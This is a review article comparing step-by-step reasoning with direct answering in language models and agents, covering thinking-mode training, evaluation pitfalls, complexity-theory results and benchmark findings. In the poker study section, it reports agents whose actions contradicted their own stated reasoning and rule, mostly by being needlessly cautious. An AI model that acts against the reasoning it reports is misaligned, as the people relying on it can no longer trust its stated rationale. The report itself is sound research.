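# Step-by-step reasoning and direct answering in LLM agents: correctness, variability and the use of examples

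## What are the two modes, and how are they compared?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from all the text before it, including its own output. In direct answering, the model gives its answer without first writing any intermediate steps. In explicit reasoning, or chain of thought, the model has been prompted or trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer, so it computes the answer from the question and those steps together.

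An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It picks an action, such as a web search or a tool call, receives the result, and continues until the task ends. The choice between reasoning step by step and answering directly therefore comes up repeatedly. Writing out the steps uses more tokens, which adds cost and delay. People who build agents want to know when the steps improve correctness or consistency enough to justify this, and when a few solved examples in the prompt would work as well.

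Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define explicit reasoning as two draws from one model π. Given a question x, the model first generates steps y₁ to y_T and then an answer a that depends on the question and the steps:

y₁…y_T ~ π(· | x), then a ~ π(· | x, y₁…y_T)

Direct answering omits the middle part, so a ~ π(· | x). The network may still do a good deal of computation internally. Li and colleagues call multi-step inference that stays in the model's hidden states "implicit reasoning". So the two modes differ in what the model writes down, which an evaluator can observe and to some extent control.

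### One question, answered both ways

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, show the difference on a problem from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The problem is to find the number by which 10 should be multiplied in order to divide it by 2/3. The correct answer is 3/2. For step-by-step reasoning, they gave the problem to a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and added the phrase "Let's think step by step." The model restated the problem, worked through it and reached 3/2 after 218 tokens. For the direct answer, they started the model's reply with the opening of the answer box and let it add at most 16 tokens. The model wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong because it is the whole calculation rather than the multiplier.

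One question is not enough to compare accuracy, but the difference in length is typical. Across 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters generated about one token per direct answer, and 245 and 197 tokens per answer with chain of thought.

Many current models also have a thinking mode, in which a model trained to reason writes a long chain of thought before it replies. *HyperThink* (2026) describes this mode as adding a stretch of text, the thinking trace, between the question and the response. Turning thinking off removes the trace, but the response can still contain a step-by-step solution. "Thinking off" is therefore different from "direct answering", and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion in published comparisons.

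### Three levels at which the choice arises

In a single model call, a developer has up to three controls: the prompt, a switch that turns thinking on or off, and reasoning effort, a graded setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's effort scale runs from none to max and Anthropic's from low to max, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models. Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight model Inkling, uses a number between 0 and 1. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.) According to Anthropic's documentation, nobody can switch thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2, but the model decides when to think, and the effort setting controls how deeply.

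Before each action, an agent can write out its reasoning or act at once, so a run of twenty actions contains twenty such choices. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, formally contrast an agent's run with an ordinary exchange, which ends after one prompt and one response. An agent repeatedly receives an observation of its environment's state and takes an action, which may be plain text or an operation such as a tool call. The environment then moves to a new state that depends on the old one and on the action. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, describes two settings that control when the open-weight model GLM-5 reasons. Its "interleaved thinking" puts a reasoning block before every response and tool call, and its "turn-level thinking" lets the developer turn reasoning on or off for each request in a conversation.

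The largest choice is whether to start a multi-step run at all. A component called a router sends each request either to the fast path, which is one short model call or a stored result, or into the full loop. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash both ways, though on different tasks. A hard multiple-choice science question, answered in one call with a minimal system prompt and no tools, took 1,360 output tokens on average. A bioinformatics problem with data files and a command line took 20.5 turns and about 258,000 tokens, including the context the model rereads at every turn.

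These levels are separate in principle. A system can reason at length in one call, or take twenty actions without any reasoning. But commercial settings often tie them together. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* describes an effort setting that controls how long the model thinks, but also how many files it opens, how much checking it does and how far it gets in a long task before reporting back to the user. If an agent does better at high effort, longer thinking is only one possible reason.

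### How one model learns both modes

Raschka explains that reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code. A correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. The reward does not depend on the intermediate steps, but the model still learns to write long reasoning, backtrack and correct itself. After this training, the model reasons by default, and developers must train it further to add a direct-answering mode.

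Tencent's *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* describes a simple way to train one model in both modes. Every training example has a "think" block followed by an answer. The block contains step-by-step reasoning in slow-thinking examples and is empty in fast-thinking ones. Users choose a mode by adding a thinking or no-thinking tag to their message. Without a tag, the model defaults to slow thinking.

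Qwen3 uses nearly the same layout, and Raschka distinguishes two ways of switching between modes. The tag in the message is a soft switch, which works only as far as the model has learned to follow it. With a hard switch, the software that formats the conversation starts the model's reply with an empty, closed think block, and the model continues with the answer. The soft switch can stop working in a later release. According to the documentation of T-Systems, which hosts several open models, Qwen 3.6 still reasons when a user types the no-thinking keyword, so developers have to set a parameter instead.

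Effort levels need a signal with more than two values. Raschka describes two training methods, which developers can combine. The first is to fine-tune the model on prompts labelled with an effort level, each paired with a response of the desired length. The second is to use reinforcement learning with an effort level e in the system message and subtract a penalty λ(e) from the reward for every token the model generates. The penalty is larger when e is lower, which pushes the model towards shorter reasoning. Inkling's developers trained it in roughly this second way, although they have not published the exact formula.

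Other laboratories train separate specialists first. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's researchers gave each training problem a token budget. A correct answer within the budget scored 1, a wrong one scored 0, and any response that ran over the budget scored −1. They trained nine specialist models, using generous, middling and tight budgets in each of three domains, and then distilled them into one model. DeepSeek also built V4 from specialists, each with its own length penalty and context window. V4's maximum setting adds an instruction that demands absolute maximum effort. Raschka points out that this instruction would not have the same effect on an arbitrary model, because the behaviour comes from training. OpenAI has not disclosed its method, so Raschka's account of the GPT models is informed guesswork.

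"Low" and "high" therefore have no common meaning across providers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared modes in five model families and warns that the computation behind each provider's setting is not fully comparable.

### Grounding examples and the two-by-two design

An alternative to explicit reasoning is to use grounding examples, which are solved cases that a developer places in the prompt to show the model what a correct answer looks like. The examples may be the same for every request, or the system may retrieve the most similar past cases each time. Prompting without examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a small number of them is called few-shot. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes examples that give only the answers from those in few-shot chain-of-thought prompts, which give the steps that lead to an answer.

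Prompts often both ask for step-by-step reasoning and include examples, which makes it impossible to tell which of the two affected the results. Testing all four combinations (neither, reasoning only, examples only, and both) separates their effects.

| | No examples | Grounding examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct answering** | A | B |
| **Explicit reasoning** | C | D |

Each letter stands for the accuracy in that cell. C − A is the gain from reasoning without examples, B − A is the gain from examples without reasoning, and D − B is the gain from reasoning when examples are included. If A is 50%, B 70%, C 72% and D 74%, reasoning adds 22 points without examples but only 4 with them, so the gains from reasoning and examples largely overlap on this task. An evaluator who ran only A and D would find a gain of 24 points and might well credit all of it to reasoning.

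*SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the characters of a text, uses the crossed design. It includes two models that ran with thinking both on and off, at zero, one and four examples.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that examples containing steps impose a style and a format as well as providing information, and that the effort of complying can distract a model that already reasons well. A low score in cell D may reflect this distraction and be weak evidence of the value of the examples' content. A careful study therefore reports whether its examples showed steps or only answers.

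### What a fair comparison holds fixed

One way to compare the modes is to use the separate "thinking" and "instruct" versions that some developers release at the same model size, though these may differ in other ways too. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which uses five such pairs, explicitly does not assume that the two versions differ by a single training stage. A more controlled comparison keeps the same weights and changes only the reasoning parameter.

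The prompt should differ only in the part under test. Ariel and colleagues reworded only the sentence that asks for the final answer, and this changed which model seemed to gain more from chain of thought in 13% of model pairs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Answer format can also mislead. One large Qwen model in their study omitted the required box from 31,129 of its 38,251 direct answers on GSM8K. A strict scorer counts an answer without the box as an error even if the number is correct.

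Models with the same total token limit can still be constrained differently. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), most models had a single limit of 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together, while two Claude models had separate limits of 16,384 for each. A model that spends 30,000 tokens of a shared limit on reasoning has fewer than 2,800 left for its answer, whereas a model with separate limits always has 16,384. In agents, the effect of a limit can be mistaken for a difference in ability. Kassis gave an agent either a one-line system prompt or a long professional profile, and the runs with the profile solved fewer problems. They also hit the token or time limit in 88 of 180 attempts, against 61 of 180 for the short prompt. Among the first-run attempts that finished, the solve rates were almost equal, at about 88%, although the prompt itself affects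 which attempts finish.

Finally, both sides of the comparison need the same number of runs, and more than one. In three runs of that agent experiment on the same 60 problems, the long profile was 11.7 points worse, then 18.3 points worse, then level, so any one run alone would have been misleading.

### When the direct answer is not direct

Evaluators usually just ask for a direct answer, but many models reason anyway. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, nothing prevented the model from writing out its working. When they asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer, 43% of the replies on GSM8K were longer than 16 tokens, with the share ranging from 0% to 100% across models. Length is a loose measure of reasoning because some long replies only restate the question, but a language model acting as judge found reasoning steps in 63% of the long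 GSM8K replies and in at most 1% of the short ones. A third of the replies were still long when the models were told not to show any working under any circumstances. When asked for only the answer to the question about dividing 10 by 2/3, the Qwen3 model wrote 84 tokens, including its working, and answered correctly.

The benefit of reasoning looks smaller when the model also reasons in the direct-answer condition. With its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher on MATH-500 with chain of thought than when it was asked to answer directly. The gain was 16.0 points when the comparison was with forced answers, which the researchers began for the model and cut short.

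The leak also affects the two-by-two design. Five examples with answers alone cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, so moving from cell A to cell B both adds examples and removes unrequested reasoning. The measured effect of the examples was −5.67 points when direct answers were requested and +2.87 points when they were forced. However, forcing an answer by starting the reply and cutting it short changes how some models answer. Ariel and colleagues conclude that a team should measure the kind of direct answer it will deploy, and that any report should state how the evaluators obtained the direct answers and how many were long.

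A comparison can also go wrong because a provider's lowest reasoning setting may not turn reasoning off. Kassis wanted to test whether a detailed system prompt could replace the model's own reasoning, and planned to compare low with high reasoning. The provider rejected "high" for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Kassis requested "minimal" instead. The usage logs showed reasoning tokens in 536 of 586 queries on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and in 183 of 189 on ChemBench, a chemistry test. With the short system prompt, the model used 592 reasoning tokens per SuperGPQA question at "minimal" and 591 at "low". Kassis therefore rightly declined to treat the experiment as a test without reasoning.

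The name of a setting is therefore poor evidence of what a model did, and the reasoning-token count in the usage log is much better. The same name can mean different things even across one company's models. According to Docker's documentation for its agent software, older OpenAI reasoning models produce hidden reasoning tokens even when a developer sets the thinking budget to "none", but from GPT-5.6 onward "none" turns reasoning off.

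## Why can written steps reach answers that a single pass misses?

Most large language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers in order. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer question increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers. According to *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (2025), a model that answers directly therefore cannot carry out a computation that needs more successive stages than it has layers.

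Written steps lift this limit because each token the model writes goes back through all its layers. If a model with 64 layers writes 200 tokens before its answer, it gets 200 more passes, or 12,800 more layers of computation in sequence. Attention also carries internal values from earlier tokens to later ones, but only from a lower layer to a higher one, so the model has to write down a result computed near the top of the stack before it can build on it. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) compare each written token to a recurrent state, a memory that a network updates and then reads again.

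### A worked example

Suppose the letters A to E stand in a row, and a list of instructions swaps two positions at a time. The task is to give the final order. A model that reasons in writing can record the row after every swap:

- start: A B C D E
- swap positions 1 and 2: B A C D E
- swap positions 2 and 5: B E C D A
- swap positions 1 and 3: C E B D A

Each written line depends only on the previous line and one instruction, so the work per line stays the same however many instructions there are.

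A model that answers directly has to combine the whole list of swaps inside its layers. Two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement, so the model could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore handle short lists but runs out of layers on long ones, unless a much faster method exists. Complexity theorists widely believe that none does, but nobody has proved it.

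*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested tasks of this kind, including composing permutations (rearrangements like the ones above) and repeated squaring. Chain of thought greatly raised accuracy, especially in transformers with few layers, where the gain should be largest if the argument is correct.

### What the theorems prove

The formal results compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Merrill and Sabharwal start from earlier proofs that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Some of the gates may take a majority vote of their inputs.

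They then let the model write t(n) tokens before answering an input of n tokens, and prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input. It includes every problem that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, can solve in t(n) steps, because a transformer can imitate those steps by writing about t(n) tokens. Every problem in the set can be solved with about t(n) + log n units of memory.

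How much a model gains from written steps therefore depends heavily on their number. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where such a short chain would help. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. The row of five letters is such a machine, since its 120 possible orders are its states and each instruction moves it from one to another. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Running a large model for that many steps would often be impractical.

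These results require the model's numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. The constructions that show what written steps can do also assume idealised attention, which averages evenly over the tokens it selects, and slightly non-standard masking and normalisation. The claim that direct answering is weaker depends on unproved but widely accepted conjectures, for example that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable by circuits of logarithmic depth.

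*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves a similar gap for solving a system of m linear equations modulo a prime number. For any transformer with a fixed number of layers and a width that grows only polynomially with m, direct answering fails at some system size. With written steps, a transformer with four layers and constant width can solve a system of any size.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* assumes less precise arithmetic, with a constant number of bits per value. Under that assumption, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class strictly smaller than TC⁰ because its circuits have no majority gates. Parity, the simple task of telling whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times, is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰, so whether a transformer can in principle answer it directly depends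 on the precision assumed. If the transformer writes T steps and its width grows with log n, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve.

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length and whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them, so they predict little about any particular benchmark. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tries to connect the theory to benchmarks by assigning them to complexity classes. Its 8-billion-parameter model gained 59.9 points from chain of thought, and only benchmarks the paper classed as P-complete (among the hardest problems in P) benefited. This fits the theory, but a complexity class describes an infinite family of problems, so assigning a fixed set of exam questions to one is a matter of judgement. For example, the paper treats ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, as a form of parity,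 which is debatable.

### How much one call can carry

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning*, use information theory to derive an upper limit on accuracy. Their "single pass" is one model call, including any chain of thought, so the limit applies to both step-by-step reasoning and direct answering. They study multi-hop questions, where each lookup depends on the answer to the previous one. An example is finding the birth date of the lead actor in a film whose director also wrote a certain book.

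The bound has two main quantities, both in bits. The information demand β is the uncertainty about the answer, given the question and the context. The output capacity C is the entropy of the model's output, which limits how much information the output can carry. Since the output can remove at most C bits of uncertainty, at least β − C bits remain. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how much uncertainty can remain if a predictor is accurate. With N possible answers, the two facts together give

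h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) log₂(N − 1) ≥ β − C

where Acc is the accuracy and h is the binary entropy function, which is never more than 1 bit. If all the candidate answers are about equally likely, this simplifies to

Acc ≤ min{1, (C + 1)/β}

Wan and colleagues call the resulting shape an "accuracy cliff". With a capacity of 200 bits, perfect accuracy is possible up to a demand of 201 bits, and above that the maximum accuracy falls. The drop is more gradual than a cliff, since the maximum is still 50% at a demand of 402 bits.

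To make testable predictions, they assume that demand grows with the context length L and the number of hops h as β = β₀ + αLγ^(h−1), so each additional hop multiplies the context term αL by γ. They then built 7,200 synthetic questions about fictional people and companies. The relevant facts appear out of order, mixed in with many similar false leads. The scores below are for Qwen3-14B. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

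| Hops | Direct, 500 tokens | Chain of thought, 500 tokens | Direct, 4,000 tokens | Chain of thought, 4,000 tokens | Direct, 10,000 tokens | Chain of thought, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Written steps barely improve the score on one-hop questions, which have no intermediate result to carry forward. On four-hop questions in a short context, they raise the score from 0.26 to 0.98. In the longest contexts, they are no longer enough to keep the score high.

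When Wan and colleagues fitted their formula to these scores, the average error was 0.03 for chain of thought and 0.10 for direct answers. In the fit, chain of thought had nearly twice the capacity of direct answering (131 against 67.5) and a lower γ (2.1 against 3.0).

The fit is good evidence that accuracy falls steeply as hops and length increase, but weak evidence for the theory behind the formula. In this benchmark the question and context fully determine the answer, so β as defined is zero, and the fitted β is instead a general measure of difficulty. The fit also cannot measure capacity in bits, because multiplying C + 1, β₀ and α by the same number leaves the curve unchanged. The fitted curve is not a true upper limit on accuracy either, since the model scored 0.49 on four-hop questions in 4,000 tokens, where the chain-of-thought parameters give a maximum of 0.37.

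The practical suggestion has stronger support. Wan and colleagues also built InfoQA, which splits a question into one-hop questions and makes a separate call for each. After every answer, it rewrites the remaining question and discards the earlier reasoning. On questions with two to four hops, InfoQA averaged 0.86, against 0.73 for a single chain of thought. When they kept the old reasoning in the prompt, the average fell to 0.78, so a long written chain can hurt the performance of the model that wrote it.

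### What models manage without written steps

A network with dozens of layers should easily be able to do two lookups in a row, but ordinary training may not teach it to chain them internally. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether it does, using models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained from scratch on one or two trillion tokens.

In a test by Allen-Zhu, a prompt of about 100 tokens gives the birth years of three people and then links each of three others to one of them. For example, it might give Ann's year and add that Bob's is the same. The model then has to finish a sentence about when Bob was born, without writing anything in between. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. When a similar prompt stated the year directly, every model scored at least 99.1%. With the extra link, the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about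 50%, and every other model stayed within 5 percentage points of guessing. Most of those transformers' advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

The models are limited here by what they learned, not by what their architecture can express. Allen-Zhu tested base models, which had no later training in following instructions or reasoning, and notes that larger models trained on more data may well do better. Qwen3-14B's direct score of 0.78 on two-hop questions in short contexts is consistent with this, although the task was different and some of its "direct" answers may have contained steps.

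A model can also combine internal and written reasoning. Allen-Zhu points out that a model able to take two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep with a chain of the same length. Better internal reasoning would therefore shorten the chains a model needs, but written steps would still be useful.

### How far ahead models plan

If a model had already worked out the solution before it started writing, its chain of thought would only report a finished computation. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such advance plans with a method called Tele-Lens, which trains small networks, or probes, on the model's internal state at each point in its reasoning. The probes predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the chain. The researchers tested two models on 12 tasks. One was Qwen3-32B, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter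 model that they had trained on these tasks to give planning the best chance of appearing.

Without written steps, the models did little better than guessing on Parity and on Cycle, which asks whether two points in a graph lie on the same loop. With written steps, the probe could read the answer to Parity only at the very end. After the smaller model had counted all but the last digit, the probe's probability for the right answer was 0.51, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.97 after the last digit. The prompt contained every digit from the start, so the model could have looked ahead, but the probe's output showed no sign that it had.

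On questions about knowledge and common sense, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer fairly well within the first few tokens of the chain. These early predictions were still less accurate than the model's direct answers on almost every task, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than the result of a completed plan. Predictions of upcoming tokens also worsened quickly the further ahead those tokens were. The probes could estimate chain length well mainly on tasks such as Parity, where it depends on input length.

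These results do not rule out longer plans, because a probe can miss information stored in a form it cannot read. They are consistent with the serial argument, however. On tasks with many dependent steps, the models seem to compute the answer as they write.

### How many of the steps are necessary

A model may need some written steps without needing all the ones it writes. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured the excess in four reasoning models on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and MATH-500. They divided each correct chain into N steps, cut it off after the first step, then after the second, and so on, and each time forced the model to answer. If k* is the earliest cut at which the answer was correct, the redundancy is

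ρ = 1 − k*/N

In 1,880 correct chains, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across eight combinations of model and problem set. In six of them, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the chains. In one extreme case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps about the domain of a logarithm, although the first step contained what it needed. In another, it needed all 45 steps to convert between number bases.

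Redundancy fell on harder problems, as expected from the serial argument. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 19.0 on the hardest. Even on the hardest level, redundancy was between 46% and 85% across the four models.

These figures probably overstate how much of a chain a developer could cut. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, had to answer from the same partial chains, redundancy was only 31% to 60%. The models that wrote the chains may have been solving part of the problem internally once forced to answer. Zhai and colleagues also counted the first cut that gave the correct answer, even if later cuts didn't, and they excluded chains that ended in a wrong answer.

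Unnecessary steps are also hard to recognise in advance. Zhai and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped the model when two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. On DeepSeek-R1, the rule cut the text by 68% but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate number before it finishes the calculation.

One explanation for excessively long reasoning chains is that training rewards correct answers regardless of length. If extra steps never do harm, then provably no policy with a finite average length is optimal under such a reward, since one more attempt can only raise the chance of success. That condition may not hold in practice. Among DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 responses, accuracy was 93% for fairly short ones and 44% for the longest tenth. However, harder problems tend to produce longer chains, so length itself may not be the cause.

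### Does an agent act on the reasoning it states?

For an agent, useful reasoning also has to determine the action. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined this in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker. Before the agents acted, Wang asked them to write down their equity (the estimated chance of winning), the pot odds (the share of the final pot that they must pay to stay in), a decision rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

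The agents' actions almost always matched their stated decisions. The two conflicted in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although only 62% of DeepSeek's responses contained a readable decision. When Wang's software inferred Haiku's decision from phrases in its free text instead of an explicit label, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4%, largely because the text included several possible actions before the final choice.

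The step from the reasoning to the decision was weaker. Wang compared each decision with the one the rule gives when a simulation estimates the equity, and sorted the errors by cause.

| Cause of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate too far off | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Decision contradicted the agent's own rule and numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

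In one poker hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and correctly restated the rule, under which it should have raised. But it called, reasoning that the hand was marginal. Of Haiku's 218 errors of this kind, 99.5% were too cautious, which suggests a bias towards caution rather than trouble comparing two numbers.

The simulator's rule simplifies good poker, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable plays. The check against the agent's own rule avoids this problem because it only tests whether the decision follows from what the agent wrote. Written reasoning can fail that check even when every number in it is right. Wang found that a stricter prompt, with instructions to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, reduced Haiku's contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions.

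## On which questions does step-by-step reasoning improve correctness?

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that writing out steps before answering helps language models mainly with mathematics, formal logic and other problems that involve manipulating symbols. Many researchers had assumed it would help with almost any reasoning question. Newer studies support much of the paper's finding but also report some large gains on other kinds of questions. Several of these studies are too small to separate real effects from chance.

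### The pattern in 2024

Sprague and colleagues first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and selected the 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering on the same model and dataset. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. When a paper had tried several prompts, they used the best one for each mode so that a badly worded prompt would not determine the result.

Chain of thought raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. The gain was 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count that difference as a success, because a developer could use the extra computation to generate several direct answers and combine them. Some of the larger gains outside mathematics and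 logic also came from largely symbolic tasks, such as a spatial task that mainly required the model to count steps.

They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each answered a question once per prompt. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and up to 41.6 on the competition problems in MATH. On questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension, it scored about the same as direct answering.

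They tested whether the smaller gains exceeded chance for all 14 models on the 13 datasets that covered knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning. They used a very strict significance threshold because they were making 182 comparisons. Chain of thought brought a significant gain in 59 of them, and 26 of those were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two broad collections of exam questions that include mathematics.

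Sprague and colleagues then split the exam questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. As much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign. The sign is a convenient marker of calculation, but a developer can't always check for it in advance because it may appear only in the response. The researchers found no feature that predicted a gain on questions without mathematics.

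### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Solving a mathematical word problem involves turning it into a calculation (planning) and then doing the calculation (execution). For example, if a reported attendance of 48 overstates the true number by 20%, planning means recognising that the true number is 48 divided by 1.2, and execution means working out that this is 40.

Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution by having models write the plan as a short computer program, or as logical formulas for logic problems. In one condition the model answered immediately after writing the plan, and in another it worked through the plan in text. In a third condition, conventional software executed the plan.

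For many models and datasets, most of the gain over direct answering required the model to work through a plan in text, not just have one. This was especially true for problems with a lot of arithmetic. In most cases, conventional software carried out the plan better than the model did. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results, though it does this less reliably than software. This would also explain the small gains on common-sense questions, which involve little calculation.

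### Common sense and judgement in newer models

The models in that study came out before thinking modes were common. Recent studies usually run one model with thinking on and off, and a model with thinking off may still write steps in its reply. Ariel and colleagues estimate how much this shrinks the measured gain. If a share w of the requested direct answers is long enough to contain working, then

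gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over requested answers, close to the measured 2.7. A small difference between scores with thinking on and off is therefore weak evidence that written steps are useless.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested common sense with 100 trick questions that people should find easy. One question is whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

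Neither gain is clearly larger than chance could produce. Tang describes 10 runs per question, but the published totals are out of 300 answers, which implies three runs per question. If those answers were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 3.5 points. Tang also translated the questions into Chinese. On the Chinese versions, thinking lowered the score by 5.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.3 points for Opus 4.6.

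The differences between categories are larger but are based on even less data. Each of the 20 categories has five questions, so with three runs, one answer changes a category's score by 6.7 percentage points. The table shows how much thinking changed the score, in percentage points, for five of the categories.

| Category | Typical mistake | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social intent | Taking a request or sarcasm literally | +26.7 | +33.3 |
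| Answer in plain sight | Overlooking an answer stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Default assumptions | Filling in details from stereotypes | 0.0 | +20.0 |
| Scope of words | Confusing "exactly" with "at least", for example | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Everyday physics | Repeating common misconceptions | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Both models did better with step-by-step reasoning on questions about social intent and questions with answers in plain sight, so these gains are the most likely to be real. Tang attributes the losses to overthinking, in which a model first reaches the right answer and then abandons it after further reasoning. The experiment did not test this explanation, and on questions about the scope of words, one model improved while the other got worse.

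*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which compared the modes on predicting how individual people had answered survey questions, fits the 2024 pattern better. Thinking changed accuracy by at most 2 points, and only one model's shift, a gain of 1.6 points, was statistically significant. Thinking did improve another measure, in the best case raising the correlation between predictions and real answers from 0.504 to 0.590. It also made each prediction 3 to 21 times slower.

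*Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes similar results from an earlier benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench. Extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategy games. The benchmark also contains 72 domains in which extra reasoning brought little or no gain.

### Finding explanations

Doctors and detectives often have to infer the best explanation for incomplete evidence, which philosophers call abduction. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answering on 21 datasets of such problems. They took 50 cases from each and sampled three answers per case from eight models.

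On average across the datasets, chain of thought helped four models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.5 4B. The other four stayed about level or lost up to 1.5 points. Neither size nor model family explains which models improved. Qwen 3.5 4B gained the most, at 10.2 points, while the 2B version lost slightly.

The two Qwen gains are uncertain, however, because Qwen models often failed to follow chain-of-thought instructions and their scores cover only the answers they completed. Salimi and colleagues also warn against comparing the overall averages in their main table, where all eight models seem to gain from chain of thought. The direct-answer averages include harder interactive tasks, which the models attempted only in that mode.

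The kind of problem made a clearer difference. NeuLR is a set of logic problems in which the model has to chain premises together. Its scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.7 | 66.0 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.7 | 64.7 | +6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.0 | 70.7 | +16.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 52.7 | 66.7 | +14.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 64.0 | +34.0 |
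| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.0 | 62.0 | +34.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 13.3 | 68.0 | +54.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 3.3 | 37.3 | +34.0 |

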